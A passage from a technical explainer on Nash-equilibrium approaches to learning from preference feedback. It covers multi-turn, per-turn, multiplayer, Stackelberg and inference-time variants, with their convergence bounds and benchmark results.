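Formenti and colleagues try to find comparisons that the judge gets wrong so that people can label them. They train several preference models on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign of a possible mistake. They then train one policy to write a reply that causes little disagreement, and a second policy, which sees that reply, to write an alternative that causes as much as possible. In small experiments with simulated true preferences, the trained policies produced more comparisons on which the preference models disagreed strongly and their average verdict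 was wrong. The method can't detect a mistake that all the models share, and models trained on the same data could easily share a bias toward long replies.

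## Which other settings has the method been carried to?

In the game described so far, two equal players each give one reply to a prompt, and a developer solves the game during training. Researchers have since studied versions with longer exchanges, more players, or one player moving first, and versions where the computation happens when the model answers.

### Conversations of several turns

A chatbot that asks for missing details may give a much better answer one turn later, which a comparison of single replies would miss. Shani, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore have the judge compare finished conversations. Both players start from the same prompt, and each talks to its own copy of the user for H turns. This is a *Markov game*, in which each move changes the situation the player faces next. The game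 is still symmetric, so one policy can play both sides.

The update now needs a way to credit a single reply for the whole conversation's result. Write s for the conversation so far. Let Q_t(s, y) be the win rate that the current policy can expect against itself if it gives reply y at s and then continues as usual, minus the KL penalties still to come. The opponent's conversation starts from the original prompt, not from s, so a reply earns credit for leading to a better conversation than the policy usually has. The method, MTPO, uses Q in place of the win rate in the regularised mirror descent update:

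π_{t+1}(y | s) ∝ π_t(y | s)^(1−ητ) μ(y | s)^(ητ) exp(η Q_t(s, y)).

Updating each turn separately solves the whole game because both parts of the objective are sums over turns. The KL divergence between two policies' conversations is the sum of the expected divergences at each turn, since the user's probabilities cancel. Similarly, the gains measured by Q at each turn sum to the difference in win rate.

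With step size 2/(τ(t + 2)), the latest version satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) ≤ 32HB² / (τ²(t + 1)),

where B is the largest size of Q. It is at most 4τH log(1/μ_min) or 1, whichever is larger, and μ_min is the smallest positive probability that the reference model gives to any reply. Unless τ is tiny, the first value is larger. Then τ cancels and the bound becomes 512H³ log²(1/μ_min)/(t + 1). If the rarest reply has a log-probability of −200, this falls below 1 after about 20 million updates for one turn and 20 billion for ten. Liu and colleagues' rate avoids μ_min but covers only single replies.

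The practical version trains a second network to estimate how well a conversation is going. It also drops the penalty for moving away from the latest policy, so it doesn't carry out the update in the theorem.

Shani and colleagues tested the method on simulated lessons, in which one model teaches a topic to another playing a student. Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and judged the results. A variant of MTPO with Nash-MD's blended opponent beat RLHF on whole conversations 71% of the time with 770 million parameters and 86% with 3 billion. Training on comparisons of single turns worked much less well. When both methods were trained this way, Nash-MD beat RLHF only 37% of the time under a smaller judge, probably because, according to the paper, the single-turn verdicts were inaccurate and Nash-MD optimised them further.

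In a second test, a model sells cars, and a Bradley-Terry formula turns the sale price into the judge's preferences, so they can't cycle. MTPO still reached an average price score of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for RLHF, when both used learned judges. Its lead in this test must therefore have a cause other than cyclic preferences.

### A verdict after every turn

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) has the judge compare the two conversations after every turn and adds up the H win rates. This gives more feedback, but it also changes the game's payoffs. Suppose one policy answers immediately and another asks a clarifying question first. The judge prefers the immediate answer 80% of the time after the first turn, but prefers the other conversation 70% of the time after the second. The policy that answers immediately wins with 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 points out of 2,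 even though it usually loses when the finished conversations are compared. Extra weight on early turns makes more sense in step-by-step mathematics, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Their first method, MPO, applies multiplicative weights at every turn. Bringing the average policy to a point where neither player can gain more than δ by switching takes at most

16H⁴ log(1/π_min) / δ²

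updates, where π_min is the smallest probability that the starting policy gives to any reply.

The second method, OMPO, adds optimism. The difficulty is that a conversation's probability is a product of several reply probabilities, so the payoff is no longer linear in the policy. OMPO instead updates the *occupancy measure* d(s, y), which is the probability that the policy reaches s and gives reply y there. The payoff is linear in d, so the familiar extrapolation 2g_t − g_{t−1} works again, with g_t(s, y) as the win rate at that turn. The number of updates falls to

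10H log(1/d_min) / (ηδ),

so the error shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. For five turns, δ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, MPO's bound is 40,000 log(1/π_min) and OMPO's is 200 log(1/d_min). The second logarithm is larger because d_min covers everything in the conversation up to that reply, but it is unlikely to be 200 times larger.

Both guarantees apply to an average policy, which here means choosing one version at the start of a conversation and using it until the end. Choosing again at every turn would produce a different policy.

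In simulated grid worlds with exact values, OMPO reached very low exploitability after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000. The language model experiments simplify both methods by keeping only the latest version of the model and estimating Q from the current turn alone, with both replies continuing the same conversation. This makes MPO close to SPPO applied at every turn. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 6.78 out of 10 on a multi-turn benchmark with OMPO, 6.73 with MPO and 6.58 with SPPO on whole conversations, up from 6.22 before training. Optimism made almost no difference over so few rounds.

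### More than two players

A policy that trains against one opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game with n players, each of whom tries to beat the other n − 1. A policy π* is an equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another policy while the others use π*.

When the payoff is the average of the pairwise win rates, as in the paper's update, this equilibrium is the same as the two-player one. If everyone else uses π*, a reply y scores P(y ≻ π*) regardless of the number of opponents. No player can gain by switching exactly when this score is at most one half for every y, which is the two-player condition. The paper's definition of the game also allows a judge that picks one winner from all n replies at once. The equilibrium could then be different, and it would guarantee only that no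 player gains by switching alone, not that π* wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the update, player i starts from a geometric average of the other players' policies:

π_{t+1}^i(y) ∝ [∏ π_t^j(y)]^(1/(n−1)) exp( η/(n−1) · Σ P(y ≻ π_t^j) ), with the product and sum over j ≠ i.

If all the players start from the same policy, the geometric average is that policy, and the formula reduces to ordinary multiplicative weights. The 1/√T guarantee for the average policy still holds, but the extra players don't improve it. If the players differ, each one's update starts from the others' policies instead of its own, so the two-player proof no longer applies. When each player has its own judge, the payoffs also don't sum to a constant, and the paper gives no convergence guarantee.

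The paper's version of the duality gap is also a weaker test than the usual one. It measures how much a player could gain by switching policies while its opponents stay fixed, so a policy can score well even if other opponents easily beat it.

In the practical version, past versions of the model serve as the opponents, but the current policy writes both replies in each pair. The past versions enter the loss only through their log-probabilities, which together act as a reference model. Adding players therefore changes the reference model more than it changes the opponents. If each model in the loss counts as a player, INPO already has three, because its loss contains the latest version and the original reference model as well as the policy being trained.

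With Gemma-2-9B and three rounds of training, the multiplayer method scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 56.1% and 48.0% for INPO. Going from two players to three added 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, and a fourth player added another 0.15. Preference cycles can't explain the gains, because the training judge was a reward model. Tuning might explain them, because Wu, Huang and colleagues searched for good weights on the past versions but ran INPO with its published settings.

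### One player moves first

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, make the players unequal. A *leader* gives a reply, and a *follower* sees it before trying to beat it. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. In the three-reply game, the best play is:

| Leader's reply | Follower's best answer | Leader's win rate |
|---|---|---|
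| a | b | 10% |
| b | c | 10% |
| c | a | 20% |

The leader always answers c, the reply whose worst case is least bad, whereas the Nash equilibrium mixes all three replies. Mixing can't help the leader, because the follower sees the actual reply. If the follower saw only the leader's probabilities, as in the standard Stackelberg game, the leader would use (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) and win half the time. When one reply beats all the others, the leader gives that reply and the two solutions are the same.

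A predictable leader may be useful where consistency matters, but on its own it is easier to exploit than the Nash policy. The follower is a stronger reason to use this game, because it can improve a first draft. Pásztor and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user whose combined preferences form a cycle. A user who keeps asking for another reply sees their favourite within two draws from the Nash policy 56% of the time, and within three draws 70% of the time. If a follower writes the later replies, it moves around the cycle, and the figures rise to 67% and 100%. A Nash policy that avoided repeating itself would achieve the same figures, so the example isn't a strong argument for the Stackelberg solution.

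KL penalties make the solution unique and, unlike the regularised Nash equilibrium, give it an explicit formula. The follower's policy is

ω*(y′ | y) = ω_ref(y′ | y) exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/τ_F) / Z(y),

where ω_ref is its reference model and τ_F its penalty weight. The leader then has a fixed reward for each reply, 1 − τ_F log Z(y), and faces an ordinary RLHF problem. (The paper's proof leaves the follower's penalty out of this reward, which doesn't affect uniqueness.)

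In practice, both players learn at the same time. One network plays both roles, and when it acts as the follower, it is instructed to improve the previous answer. The follower's part of the loss gets more weight so that the follower adapts faster. If gradients are exact and probabilities can be adjusted directly, the two policies, each averaged over training, come within δ of the solution after on the order of 1/δ² steps, but there is no such guarantee for the latest version of each policy.

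With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leader tied with Nash-MD, while the follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time. The follower had a second attempt, but that alone doesn't explain its win rate. When the Nash-MD model tried to improve its own replies, the new ones won only 49.3% of the time. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the starting model scored 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the leader 35.0% and the follower 44.6%. However, the follower's accuracy on instructions that a program can check was 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%.

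### Solving the game at answer time

Hosseini and colleagues leave the model's parameters alone and solve a small game for each prompt. This also works for models that a developer can reach only through an API. The steps are:

1. Draw N replies from the model.
2. Have the judge compare every pair.
3. Find the equilibrium of the game with only these N replies.
4. Draw the answer from that equilibrium.

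The main burden is the number of comparisons, which grows as N² and reaches 2,016 per prompt for N = 64. SPPO's three rounds of training took about 600,000 judge calls, which would cover only about 300 prompts here.

The developer can carry out the third step with a linear program to find the mixture with the highest guaranteed win rate against every reply on the list. Another option is optimistic mirror descent, which starts from equal probabilities and returns the average policy. With N = 64 and η = 1/2, about 880 updates guarantee that no reply on the list beats the average more than 51% of the time. Averaging is easy because each version is a list of 64 probabilities. The average is another such list, so the developer has no old networks to store or run. The win rates against each version are also exact for the judge's table, and the updates can set every probability directly. Thousands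 of updates are therefore practical, and the convergence theorem applies as written.

The harder part is extending the guarantee from the list to every possible reply. The bound of 3εC on the duality gap, where ε is the judge's error and C the largest coverage any policy can have, applies to the linear program. For mirror descent it is 5εC. Both bounds require

N ≥ 4C log(2/ε).

That is more samples than there are possible replies, since C is at least as large as the number of replies. With ε = 0.05, 64 samples are enough only for a model with at most four possible replies. A reply that a real model gives once in a million tries has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of appearing among 64 samples, and the method can't choose a reply that wasn't sampled. Poor coverage also does more harm without the reward assumption. With a reward model, the best possible error bound grows only with the square root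 of the coverage of the policy used for comparison.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 64 replies per prompt and 100 prompts from each dataset. They also tried picking the reply with the highest Borda score on the list, using the same judge. These are the win rates against the datasets' reference answers, with a tie counted as half a win:

| Dataset | One sample | Linear program | Mirror descent | Highest Borda score |
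|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from choosing among 64 replies. The linear program beats the Borda rule by 0.9 to 3.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 prompts. In 73.8% of the lists examined, the reply with the highest Borda score beat every other reply, so the equilibrium was that reply. At most about a quarter of the lists could therefore have had a cycle at the top.

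Solving the game at answer time also beat fine-tuning in a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer2. The base model won 34.2% of comparisons on its own, 50.5% with the linear program and 52.0% with mirror descent, while a version fine-tuned with Nash-MD won 41.5%. The methods didn't have equal budgets, because the fine-tuned model had only one pass through the training data and gave one reply per prompt. Fine-tuning could also make good replies common enough to appear on the list, but Hosseini and colleagues leave combining the two methods for future work.
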